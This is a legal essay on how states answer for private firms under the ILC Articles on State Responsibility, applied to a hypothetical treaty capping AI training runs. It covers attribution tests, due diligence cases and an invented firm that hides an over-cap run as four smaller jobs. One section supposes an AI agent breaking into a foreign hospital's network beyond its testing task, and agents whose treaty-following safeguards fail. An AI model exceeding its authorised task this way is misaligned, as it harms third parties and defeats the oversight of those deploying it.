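# State responsibility and due diligence when private firms break treaty limits, and what an AI treaty could add

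## How a state can answer for what a private firm does

The law of state responsibility determines whose conduct counts as a state's own, when that conduct breaches an international obligation, and what the state then owes, which is normally to stop the conduct and repair the injury. Many treaties limit work done mostly by private companies, such as shipowners, chemical manufacturers, satellite operators and seabed miners. These companies are not parties to the treaties. If one of them does what a treaty prohibits, an aggrieved state has to find another state that must answer for it, and there may not be one. A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence would face this problem immediately, because private firms train most of the largest models.

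### A company is not a party

A treaty binds the states that have joined it. A company cannot join, so it cannot itself breach the treaty. When journalists and officials say that a company has violated a treaty, they often mean that it has broken the national law its government uses to carry out the treaty. For example, a trader who ships a listed chemical without a licence commits an offence under a statute, and a national court can punish him for it. They may mean only that the company caused something the treaty was meant to prevent, whether or not a statute covers it. Or they may mean that a government has breached the treaty because of what the company did. Strictly, only this third claim alleges a breach of the treaty.

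Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), the standard text on the subject, international law alone determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful. The Commission, a UN body of legal experts who codify and develop international law, took this principle from a long line of judgments. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, Germany cited its own neutrality orders to defend its refusal to let a ship through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of today's International Court of Justice (ICJ), held that such orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. By the same reasoning, a government cannot excuse lax control of its companies by arguing that its constitution gave it no power over them. A company's offence under national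 law also does not necessarily put its government in breach, because the conduct may not violate any treaty.

International law places some duties directly on private persons, most clearly the prohibition of genocide, and a few courts have begun to describe companies as having duties too. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* contrasts the ICJ with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which found in 2025 that corporations "have obligations and responsibilities with respect to climate change". But the specific duties the Inter-American Court then listed were for states, such as passing laws that require companies to check for harm. International law still applies mainly to states, and a complaint about a company still has to be reframed as a complaint about a state.

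### The ILC Articles and their standing

No treaty sets out the general law of state responsibility. Governments, judges and arbitrators work from a text the International Law Commission finished in 2001, known as the ILC Articles. According to the Commission's guide to its own records, the UN General Assembly asked for the work in December 1953 and the Commission began it in 1955. The first special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts), F. V. García-Amador, wrote mainly about injuries to foreigners and their property, which tied the question of when a state is responsible to how it must treat foreigners. Under his successor, Roberto Ago, the Commission agreed in 1969 to codify the general principles of responsibility and leave aside the content of states' obligations. It also put off the question of responsibility for certain lawful activities, such as space and nuclear activities.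 The Commission sent a complete first draft to governments in 1996 and finished the final version, with James Crawford as rapporteur, in 2001. The final version has 59 articles (Pellet, *The ILC's Articles on State Responsibility for Internationally Wrongful Acts*).

The UN General Assembly responded on 12 December 2001 by adopting resolution 56/83, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001), without a vote. It took note of the Articles and commended them to governments "without prejudice to the question of their future adoption or other appropriate action". Taking note of the Articles did not make them binding. Tams (2002) nevertheless found the flat wording deceptive and regarded the resolution as a milestone in the development of international law.

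States have still not decided whether to turn the Articles into a treaty. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarizes the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in October and November 2025. Several delegations wanted a convention, partly to provide legal certainty and procedures for settling disputes. Others feared that negotiating one would reopen points already settled. On 15 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted another resolution, 80/159, and the committee will return to the matter in 2028.

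For now, the Articles draw their force from customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. States disagree about how much of the text is custom. Speaking for the United States, Thornton said in *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) that certain articles go beyond existing custom, but did not name them. The United Kingdom argued in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) that the text partly codifies existing law and partly proposes new law, and that states still disagree about the proportions. The International Court of Justice said in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 that the Articles reflect custom "in many respects".

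These reservations do little to weaken the basic test for state responsibility. In *Phosphates in Morocco* (1938), the ICJ's predecessor had already linked responsibility to an act that is both attributable to a state and contrary to a treaty. The ICJ applied the same two-part test in 1980, in the case about the American embassy in Tehran.

### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it under international law and breaches an international obligation that bound it at the time.

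Attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of the state. A state can act only through people, so the law has to determine which people act for it. Legislators, judges, police officers and regulators do, but an ordinary company does not, which makes it hard to hold a state responsible for private conduct.

A state's conduct includes what it fails to do. The International Law Commission observed that claims based on a failure to act are at least as common as claims based on an action. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid them. In the Tehran case, the ICJ held Iran responsible because its authorities failed to take steps that the situation plainly called for.

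Article 2 requires neither damage nor fault, though either may matter under a particular obligation. The Commission gives the example of a treaty under which each party must enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact it is in breach, and the others need not show any loss. The International Court of Justice repeated the point in 2025. Causation of damage bears on reparation, but a state can be responsible without it. This is useful for a treaty on a dangerous technology, because a state could complain of a breach before anyone was harmed.

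### Primary and secondary rules

Nearly all the rules in the ILC Articles are secondary, meaning that they determine whether a state has broken a primary rule, whose breach it is and what follows. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do, and they come from treaties and custom. Examples are a ban on a class of weapons and a duty to let ships through a canal. Secondary rules cover attribution, the timing of a breach, excuses such as necessity, reparation, and countermeasures, which are non-forcible and otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may take to press the responsible state to comply.

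If negotiators agree on a cap and say nothing about responsibility, the general secondary rules apply to the cap by default. The Commission described its Articles as residual, meaning that states may agree on different consequences for breaching a particular rule, and Article 55 preserves that freedom.

How cleanly the two kinds of rule separate is debatable. Jorritsma's doctoral thesis on human rights and humanitarian cases, *International responsibility and attribution of conduct* (2021), treats the supposedly strict division as close to dogma. Jorritsma sees the line between attribution and breach blur in cases about due diligence, the effort a state must reasonably make to prevent, stop or punish harm it does not itself commit, such as harm done by private firms. If a court finds that a government should have stopped a company, it may not have to decide whether the company's act was the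 government's.

The primary rule also determines how hard a state must try. Under an obligation of result, a state is in breach if it does not achieve the required outcome. Under an obligation of conduct, it must make the required effort, and it can meet that duty even if the harm occurs. The distinction goes back to Ago, who in 1977 separated duties to follow a specified course of conduct from duties to reach a particular result. Courts now use "conduct" more loosely, for a duty of effort. The ICJ used it in that sense for the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. If the harm occurs, a state is responsible only if it failed to take all the measures within its power.

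The ICJ also cautioned that some obligations have features of both conduct and result, and that neither type is inherently more demanding. A duty to publish an annual report is a duty of result that takes little effort, while a duty to do everything possible to prevent a disaster is a duty of conduct that may take a great deal.

### Three routes from the firm to the state

A private company's act can make a state responsible in three ways, and more than one may apply to the same event.

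A company's act may count as the state's own. General international law does not normally attribute private conduct to the state, but it makes exceptions for companies closely enough tied to the government, for instance because they exercise public powers or act on official instructions. Where an exception applies, the law treats the act as if a ministry had done it, however well officials supervised the company.

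More often, the state answers for its own failure to regulate the firm. In the climate proceedings before the ICJ, some governments argued that the emissions of private actors are not attributable to states. The court did not dispute this. It reasoned that states have a duty to regulate private actors, so a state can be responsible for failing to do so without the companies' conduct being attributed to it. That failure is easy to attribute to the state, because legislatures and regulators are state organs. The remaining dispute is about breach, meaning how much supervision the state owed and whether it fell short.

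This route works only where a primary rule contains a duty to supervise. The ICJ had first found such a duty for the climate in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states the way a judgment binds the parties to a case. Depending on the obligation, a state can be in breach as soon as it fails to legislate, before any company has misbehaved.

A treaty can also make a state answerable for a private act or for the damage it causes. The parties may agree that each of them is responsible for certain private activities as if they were its own, a special rule that replaces the general law of attribution for those activities. Alternatively, they may agree that a state must pay for damage even where nobody has acted unlawfully. The Commission classed this duty to pay as a primary obligation, which means that the damage is not itself a wrongful act of the state, but refusing to pay would be.

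A treaty can replace the general rules of state responsibility with special ones only if it does so clearly. In the ICJ's climate proceedings, some governments argued that the climate treaties had displaced the general rules, citing the Paris Agreement's provisions on loss and damage and on compliance. The court looked for a real inconsistency with the general rules or a discernible intention to exclude them. It found neither, even though states had specified, in the decision adopting the Agreement, that the loss-and-damage article provides no basis for liability or compensation. A treaty meant to hold states to stricter responsibility than general law does would presumably have to pass the same test.

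### An invented case

In this invented example, States A and B are parties to a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 operations. A training run is the process of fitting an AI model to data, and the number of arithmetic operations it takes is a common measure of its size. Firm F, incorporated in State A, carries out 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the cap, in a data centre in State B. F reports them as four separate jobs of 7.5 × 10^25 operations, each three quarters of the cap.

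Firm F is not a party to the treaty, so it cannot have broken it, though it may have broken the law of A or of B. State A is the home state, where F is incorporated, and has power over the company and its directors. State B is the host state and has power over the building and the machines. Whether either state has broken the treaty depends only on its own conduct and its own obligations, so a finding against one would not clear or condemn the other.

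The outcome depends largely on how the negotiators wrote the cap. If no party may "carry out" a larger run, the case depends on whether F's run counts as an act of A or B. If each party must take all measures in its power to prevent larger runs, it depends on what the two governments did. If each party answers for every run on its territory, B's efforts would not matter and A might not be responsible at all. Under any of these wordings, whether F's work was one run or four depends on how the treaty defines a run, which is a question about the primary rule. F's reports may also have left both governments unaware that there was anything to stop.

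## When a firm's conduct counts as the state's own

Articles 4 to 11 of the International Law Commission's (ILC) Articles set out when conduct counts as an act of the state. They give the basic rule for government bodies and list the situations in which other people's conduct also counts. The list is closed unless states agree on a special rule. International law could in theory treat everything a company does as an act of the state where it is incorporated. The ILC took a narrower approach on the grounds that a state should answer for what it does as an organization, and that people acting on their own account should not make their government responsible.

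Articles 4, 5, 7, 8 and 11 matter most for companies. Article 6 covers an organ that one state lends to another, such as a judge or a public health unit, and excludes private bodies that were never organs of the lending state. Article 9 covers people who take over public functions because the authorities have collapsed, as the Revolutionary Guards did at Tehran airport after the Iranian revolution. Article 10 covers rebels who become the government or found a new state.

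### Government bodies

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. An organ is any person or body that is part of the state's organization and acts on its behalf, from the legislature down to a town council. A regional government's conduct counts even if the national constitution gives the central government no power over it.

The character of the activity makes no difference. A ministry that rents out computing capacity acts for the state just as it does when it issues a licence. Informal guidance from officials to an industry is also state conduct, though it may not breach anything. Article 4 excludes an official's private conduct. In the *Mallén* case (1927), a claims commission set up by Mexico and the United States considered two acts by the same official. It attributed to the state the act he committed in his official capacity, although he had abused his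 position, but not the act he committed as a private person.

National law usually shows which bodies are state organs, but a state cannot escape responsibility by denying that status to a body that in fact acts as one. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, which concerned atrocities by Bosnian Serb forces during the war of the 1990s, the International Court of Justice (2007) held that a group with no official status can rank as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Everything the group does in that role then counts as the state's conduct.

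The Court called cases of complete dependence exceptional, and its ruling on the Bosnian Serb army shows how hard the test is to meet. The government in Belgrade paid some of the army's officers and gave it support that it needed for its most important operations. But Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which showed limited but real independence. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory that earned all its income from one ministry would probably not be completely dependent if its managers could still turn down a project.

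### Companies that hold public powers

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government, including private companies, when the state's law empowers them to exercise an element of governmental authority and they are using that power in the particular instance. The Commission gave the example of a security firm whose guards run a prison and may detain and discipline prisoners. In another example, a railway company with police powers acts for the state when its officers use those powers, but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages.

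The claimant does not have to show that the government controlled the decision. A company is covered even if it has full discretion over how to use its powers, and regardless of who owns it. It is harder to tell what counts as governmental authority, which the Commission left undefined because societies differ. The Commission pointed to the content of the powers, how the state confers them, their purpose, and how far the company must account to the government for their use.

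The law must authorize the conduct as an exercise of public authority. A licence to do business or permission under general regulation is not enough. A statute allowing companies to train large models under certain conditions would therefore not make their training runs acts of the state.

Article 7 attributes a body's conduct to the state even when the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the *Caire* case (1929), two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to their barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that status gave them. Spain had explained in 1898 that without such a rule, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an agent had followed orders. The rule also covers a company using public powers under Article 5, but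 not a company that has no such powers and merely acts on official instructions.

### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8 covers private persons who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct at issue. Any one of the three is enough. Unlike Article 5, it does not require the person to hold public powers, so the work may be entirely commercial.

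A state gives instructions when one of its organs tells private people to do something and they do it. The Commission had in mind people whom governments recruit as auxiliaries, send as "volunteers" to neighbouring countries, or tell to carry out missions abroad. Direction and control concern the state's power over an operation. The Court described direction as something state organs provide and the perpetrators act on, which suggests continuing guidance. It described control as something the state exercises over the action during which the wrong occurs. In either case, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct complained of must have been an integral part of it.

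The difference between instructions and control matters most when a company goes further than the government wanted. A state that gives lawful instructions does not normally assume the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. The test is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct is attributable to the state even if the company ignored particular instructions. A ministry that only orders a job is therefore less likely to be responsible for the company's violations than one that also runs it.

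State ownership of a company is not enough to attribute the company's acts to the state. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, except where the corporate form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. According to the Commission, even a company that the state created by special law is presumed to act for itself. In *SEDCO* (1987), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found no proof that Iran had used its ownership of an oil company to direct the company's seizure of property, and it did not attribute the seizure to Iran. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state where the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result, or where the company was exercising public powers.

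### How much control is enough

The leading cases on control concern armed groups. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ considered whether the United States was responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, rebels it was helping to fight the Nicaraguan government. The court held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including planning, direction and support, but not for everything the contras did. Heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States, did not prove that it had directed particular crimes. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those crimes occurred.

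The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that approach in *Tadić* (1999) because it saw no reason why the law should always demand a high degree of control. The tribunal tried individuals, but it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict because that affected which rules applied. For an organized armed force, it required "overall control", meaning that the state must not only finance and equip the force but also help plan and supervise its military operations. A claimant who shows this does not have to trace each crime to the state.

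The ICJ returned to the issue in *Bosnian Genocide*. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). Bosnia relied on *Tadić* and also argued that because genocide consists of many separate acts, the court should look at control over the whole campaign.

The Court rejected both arguments. It noted that the Yugoslav tribunal had no jurisdiction over states and had not needed to settle the law of state responsibility. It also saw no logical reason to use the same test to classify a war and to attribute a particular crime. Its main objection was that a state answers only for its own conduct, and overall control stretched the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". The Court found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled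 the massacre, so it did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent them.

| Test | What the claimant must show | What then counts as state conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence (*Nicaragua*, *Bosnian Genocide*) | The group is a mere instrument of the state, with no real autonomy | Everything the group does in that role |
| Effective control (*Nicaragua*, *Bosnian Genocide*) | The state controlled the particular operation | Acts forming part of that operation |
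| Overall control (*Tadić*) | The state financed or equipped an armed force and helped plan and supervise its operations | The force's acts, without proof for each operation |

In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court refused to relax the attribution test even for genocide, because the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. A court applying general law would therefore probably reject the argument that advanced AI is too dangerous for the ordinary test. States that want a looser test for AI would have to agree on one in the treaty.

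Some writers still prefer the overall control test for AI. An article in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that it suits AI weapons better, because opaque algorithms and weakening human control over weapons make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a violation. This is a good reason to worry about evidence, but it does not answer the ICJ's objection that the looser test holds a state responsible for conduct that is not its own.

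The choice of test could change the result for an AI company. If a ministry funded a laboratory, helped plan its research and supervised the programme, a court extending *Tadić* to companies might attribute all the laboratory's training runs to the state. Under the effective control test, a run would be attributed to the state only if the ministry had controlled that particular run. But *Tadić* concerned armed forces, and the tribunal treated private individuals separately, saying that the degree of control required depended on the facts. Even a court that favoured *Tadić* might therefore require more control over a commercial firm.

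Articles 4 and 8 have the firmest legal basis. In 2007 the ICJ treated both as customary law but left open whether the other attribution articles were too, because none of them fitted the facts. A state accused under Article 5 or Article 11 could therefore argue that the article is not customary law, though the ICJ had reached a result much like Article 11's in an earlier case about an embassy.

### Conduct a state adopts afterwards

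In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and held its staff hostage. The ICJ held in 1980 that the militants' conduct was at first not attributable to Iran, which was responsible only for its own failure to act. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities repeatedly endorsed the policy. The court held that this decision turned the continuing occupation and detention into acts of the Iranian state.

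The Commission built Article 11 partly on this case. Private conduct becomes the state's "if and to the extent that" the state acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. Both steps must be clear and unequivocal, but a court can infer them from what the state does. A government does not adopt conduct just by admitting that it happened or expressing approval. States often endorse conduct in international disputes without meaning to take responsibility for it.

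Adoption may also make a state responsible for conduct that took place before the adoption. In the *Lighthouses* arbitration (1956), Crete had begun to breach a concession agreement while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire. Greece later acquired the island, endorsed the breach and continued it, and the tribunal held Greece liable for it. The Commission saw good reason to backdate responsibility where adoption is unequivocal and unqualified. The question made no difference in the Tehran case, since Iran was already responsible for the earlier period.

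Article 11 can also help when it is unclear who was behind an operation. A group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960 and held him until he was flown to Israel. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group". The group may have been acting on Israeli instructions, which would bring the capture under Article 8. If that cannot be proved, the state's later adoption of the conduct can be enough to attribute it to the state.

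### Six cases involving AI firms

No international court has applied these rules to a company that trains AI models, so the following results are predictions. They assume a treaty that bars its parties from carrying out training runs above a cap.

If a laboratory with a defence contract also trains a commercial model above the cap, the run is probably not attributable to the state under Article 8, because under *Nicaragua* even heavy funding does not amount to control of a particular operation. The run would be attributable if the contract required it, because the laboratory would then be acting on the state's instructions. The ministry's decision to sign such a contract would in any case be an act of the state under Article 4, since entering into a contract counts as conduct.

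If the state owns part of the laboratory, the result is probably the same. A claimant would need evidence that the government used its shares or board seats to bring about this run. Minutes showing that government directors voted for it on a minister's orders would be strong evidence, but a general policy of encouraging the company to grow would not.

Attribution is clearest when a government orders a training run that exceeds the cap. The run is then the state's act under Article 8, even if the laboratory is wholly private and expects to profit. Attribution is harder to decide when the order specifies what the model must be able to do but not how large the run may be. If no laboratory could have met the specification under the cap, the excess looks incidental to the task and probably counts as the state's. If the laboratory could have met it under the cap but chose a larger run to improve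 its own products, the state has a reasonable defence.

Private evaluators, companies that test models for dangerous abilities, fall under Article 5 if a statute lets them exercise public powers, such as entering data centres or prohibiting the release of a model. If such an evaluator wrongly clears an unlawful run, the clearance is probably an act of the state, even if the evaluator broke its own rules. The run remains the laboratory's own conduct. If laboratories hire an evaluator voluntarily and it has no legal powers, its conduct is not attributable to the state.

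Whether a nationalised laboratory's conduct counts as the state's depends on how the government takes it over. If it becomes part of a ministry, Article 4 applies to all its official work. If it remains a company whose shares the state now owns, its conduct is still prima facie the company's own rather than the state's. The Commission's position on such companies is in some tension with its insistence that a state cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal entities. A court would probably look at the laboratory's functions, its powers and its relationship to other public bodies, as well as its legal form. If ministers approve each large run, the court might not need to decide whether the laboratory is part of the state, because Article 8 would apply.

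Finally, a government might learn of an unlawful training run only after it has finished, and then keep the resulting model. Knowledge alone would not make the run the state's own conduct, and neither would a minister's praise for the company or seizing the model to lock it away. If the government used the model in its ministries and announced that it stood by the way the model was made, a court could well find that the state had adopted the run under Article 11. Silent use is harder to judge, because a state can benefit from a model without accepting the training run as its own act. A treaty could make this question much less important by prohibiting the possession or use of such models. A government that kept one would then breach the treaty through its own conduct, which is attributed to the state under Article 4.

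### When an AI agent does something nobody planned

These rules assume that some person or body has acted. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, is neither a person nor a body with legal standing. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons". Articles 4 and 5 also cover an "entity", but the Commission used that word for companies, departments, commissions and similar bodies. If an agent breaks into a foreign computer system without anyone asking it to, the claimant has to connect the intrusion to people or organizations whose conduct counts as the state's own.

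Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines the problem for armed forces. A critic writing for Verfassungsblog (2024) summarizes her answer for three situations: humans directly control the system, the system operates on its own within a defined mandate but a human can override it, or the system only assists human decisions. In all three, Boutin attributes the conduct to the state because a military commander decided to deploy the system.

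The critic in Verfassungsblog objects that this analysis relies on causation, which is irrelevant to attribution. The objection has merit, since the Commission also wrote that attribution rests on legal criteria and not merely on a factual causal link. But the result still holds in most military cases, because a commander is an organ of the state and the decision to deploy is a state act under Article 4 whatever it later causes. It remains uncertain whether the system's later behaviour is also state conduct or only a consequence of the deployment. This matters if the treaty prohibits the later event, such as an intrusion, but does not regulate deployment.

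Pacholska (2022), in *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*, proposes a more direct solution for weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. If states ever field them, she suggests, it might be fairer to regard the weapons as state agents and treat them much like state organs. Article 7 would then apply by analogy, so a state could not avoid responsibility by showing that the weapon had departed from its instructions. However, this approach would extend the law beyond the persons and bodies that the ILC Articles cover.

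Neither approach is enough when a private company operates the agent, because even if the intrusion counts as the company's conduct, a claimant still has to link the company to a state. Suppose a ministry hires a company to test the ministry's own networks, and one of the company's agents breaks into a hospital's network abroad. The ministry's instructions were lawful, so the issue under Article 8 is whether the intrusion was incidental to the testing or clearly went beyond it, and the ministry would probably win. If ministry staff were running the operation with the company at the time, the state's control would make attribution much more likely. If no government was involved, the intrusion is not state conduct under any of the articles, however much damage it does.

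Proposed treaty-following AI agents would refuse to take steps that breach a designated treaty, whatever their users told them. Such agents could prevent some violations, and a treaty could require states to use no other kind. But the design would not by itself determine whose act a violation is when the safeguard fails. A state might even cite the design as evidence that it never authorized the violation, which would help it under Article 8 if it had merely instructed a company. That defence would fail if the company was using public powers, because Article 7 covers conduct that contravenes instructions. Negotiators could remove the uncertainty with a clause attributing to each party whatever its designated agents do.

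### Firm F

Firm F, the invented company that trained a model with three times the permitted computation, is privately owned and holds no public powers. No official in State A or State B told it to carry out the run or supervised the run. F's incorporation in A and the data centre's location in B are not enough to attribute its conduct to either state. If the treaty only prohibits parties from carrying out runs above the cap, neither state has breached it, and the other parties have no claim even though the treaty was meant to stop runs like F's.

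If a ministry in State B had operated the data centre, its decision to rent machines to F would be B's conduct, even though the decision was commercial. But supplying machines is different from training a model, so B might still not have carried out the run, and the treaty would need to prohibit knowingly providing the computing power. If an inspection company with statutory powers had certified F's four reports, the certificates would be B's acts under Article 5, but the run would still be F's.

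State A would be in more difficulty if its defence ministry had ordered the model. If the ministry had ordered a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the run would be A's own act. If the ministry had told F to stay below the cap, A could argue that F clearly exceeded its task. F's four separate reports would support that argument, because they would suggest that F was hiding the run's true size from the ministry as well. They would support it much less if the ministry had suggested splitting the run.

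## What due diligence requires of a state

A state may be responsible for how it dealt with a company even when the company's conduct is not legally attributable to the state. Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts to guard against harm that others cause. A state breaches this duty through its own failure to act, for example by passing no law, not enforcing a law or ignoring a warning.

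### The state's own omission

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 1988 that a state can be responsible for a private person's crime, "not because of the act itself, but because of the lack of due diligence" in preventing it or responding to it. The case concerned Manfredo Velásquez Rodríguez, a student who disappeared after armed men seized him in the Honduran capital in 1981. The court found that the kidnappers had acted under cover of public authority, but said Honduras would have been responsible even without that finding, because the authorities had failed to act on the disappearance.

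Omissions of this kind are easy to attribute, since the legislators, police officers or regulators who should have acted are state organs. Some governments' position papers on international law in cyberspace nonetheless present due diligence as an alternative to the ILC Articles, for cases in which state responsibility would otherwise be impossible to establish. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) compared these papers in *The Attribution of Omissions* and rightly found this view unconvincing, since a complaint about lax supervision is an ordinary claim of breach. Such a claim may also be easier to prove than attribution of the harmful act itself. A government that cannot show who launched a computer attack may still be able to show that another state took no reasonable steps to stop it.

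A state can fail to exercise due diligence by doing too little as well as by doing nothing. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations that a NATO-accredited centre commissioned from experts, counts ineffective or insufficient measures as omissions if better ones were feasible.

In business, "due diligence" means a company's own checks. A buyer examines a business before paying for it, for example, and a 2017 French law requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental risks in their operations. A company that skips these checks may break national law without putting its government in breach of any international duty. Careful checks by a company do not fulfil the government's duty either, although a statute requiring them could count among the measures the government has taken. The two ideas may still influence each other. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal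 on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told fellow members of the International Law Commission that nobody had drawn a clear line between the duties of states and those of private actors, and that it might be impossible to draw one.

### Warships, fumes and mines

The first major case on due diligence concerned a private shipbuilder. In July 1862, during the American Civil War, a ship left the Laird yard at Birkenhead, near Liverpool. Laird had built it for the Confederacy, the southern states fighting the United States. Britain was neutral, and American diplomats had repeatedly warned its government about the ship, but the order to detain it came too late. The ship took on guns off the Azores, became the *Alabama* and captured or destroyed more than sixty American merchant ships.

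Britain and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration under the Treaty of Washington (1871). The treaty required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from fitting out a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. Britain denied that this had been the law in the 1860s, but agreed that the arbitrators should judge its conduct by that rule.

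In September 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold. They held Britain responsible because its officials had taken no effective measures in time, despite the warnings, and not because they considered Laird's work the conduct of the British state. Britain argued that its officials had lacked the legal power to do more, but the tribunal held that a government cannot use the weakness of its own laws to excuse a failure of due diligence. It also held that a neutral must take care in exact proportion to the risk that its failure would create for the states at war.

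The arbitrators separately examined each opportunity Britain had to act. They found no lack of diligence when another Confederate ship, the *Shenandoah*, left Britain. But by three votes to two they held Britain responsible for what the ship did after it left Melbourne in February 1865, because the authorities there had let it take on extra crew.

At first the duty of due diligence protected states at war, and tribunals soon also applied it to injuries to foreigners and diplomats. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, traces this early duty to sovereignty. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber reasoned that a state claiming exclusive control of its territory must protect the rights of other states there.

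*Trail Smelter* applied the idea to pollution. A private company ran a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, and its sulphur dioxide drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In its final decision, in 1941, an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that sends seriously harmful fumes into a neighbouring country. Because the rule covers what a state permits, it applies to pollution by private companies. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set rules for running it, with instruments to record the fumes and limits on hourly emissions.

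The Trail Smelter award is weak authority for a due diligence standard, though writers often cite it for that purpose. The tribunal did not examine whether Canadian officials had been careless, and Canada had not disputed that it was responsible for the company's conduct. A reader could as easily interpret the award as applying strict responsibility, under which a state is responsible for private harm however careful it was.

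In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that a state must not "knowingly" let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The case arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court inferred that Albania knew of the mines from evidence that included its close watch on the channel. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough by itself to establish knowledge. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and it must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action.

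### Pulp mills, genocide and emissions

*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows what supervision of a company involves day to day. Argentina and Uruguay share the Uruguay River under a 1975 treaty. Uruguay authorized a Spanish company and a Finnish company to build pulp mills on its bank, and the Finnish mill went into operation. Argentina complained of pollution and of how Uruguay had made its decisions.

The ICJ held that due diligence required Uruguay to adopt appropriate rules and to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". Uruguay had to exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring their activities. If a planned industrial activity might cause significant harm across a border, the state also had to assess its environmental impact beforehand, though the Court left the content of the assessment largely to national law.

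The court found that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution, because the evidence did not show that it had failed in diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Uruguay did breach its procedural duties, because it authorized the mills before informing the joint river commission and notifying Argentina as the treaty required. A government can therefore supervise a company adequately and still breach a treaty by failing to inform its neighbours in time.

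The duty to prevent genocide is different because the people a state must restrain may be outside its territory. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the ICJ held that the Genocide Convention requires each party to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide as far as possible. The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Its extent depends on the state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. The Court measured that capacity by the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links, and what the law allowed it to do.

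Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Convention. The Court concluded that Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once those forces had decided to take Srebrenica, and that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative to avert the massacre. Serbia could not have excused itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. The Court pointed out that several states acting together might have achieved what one could not.

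The Court said in 2007 that it was not laying down general law for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent. But in its climate opinion of July 2025 (United Nations text), it relied on the same passage to support its findings that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm is a duty of effort and that the effort required depends on each state's circumstances.

In the climate proceedings, the Court held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined effect of many acts by states and private actors, even if nobody can identify a particular state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. A government therefore cannot dismiss a company's emissions just because they are negligible on their own.

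The Court required each state to regulate public and private operators within its jurisdiction or control, and to back the rules with effective monitoring and enforcement. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a digest by an environmental lawyers' network, includes the Court's example of a wrongful omission, in which a state does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private emissions. The Court did not decide whether any particular state had failed in this way, and said such a finding would require examining the individual case.

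### What a court looks at

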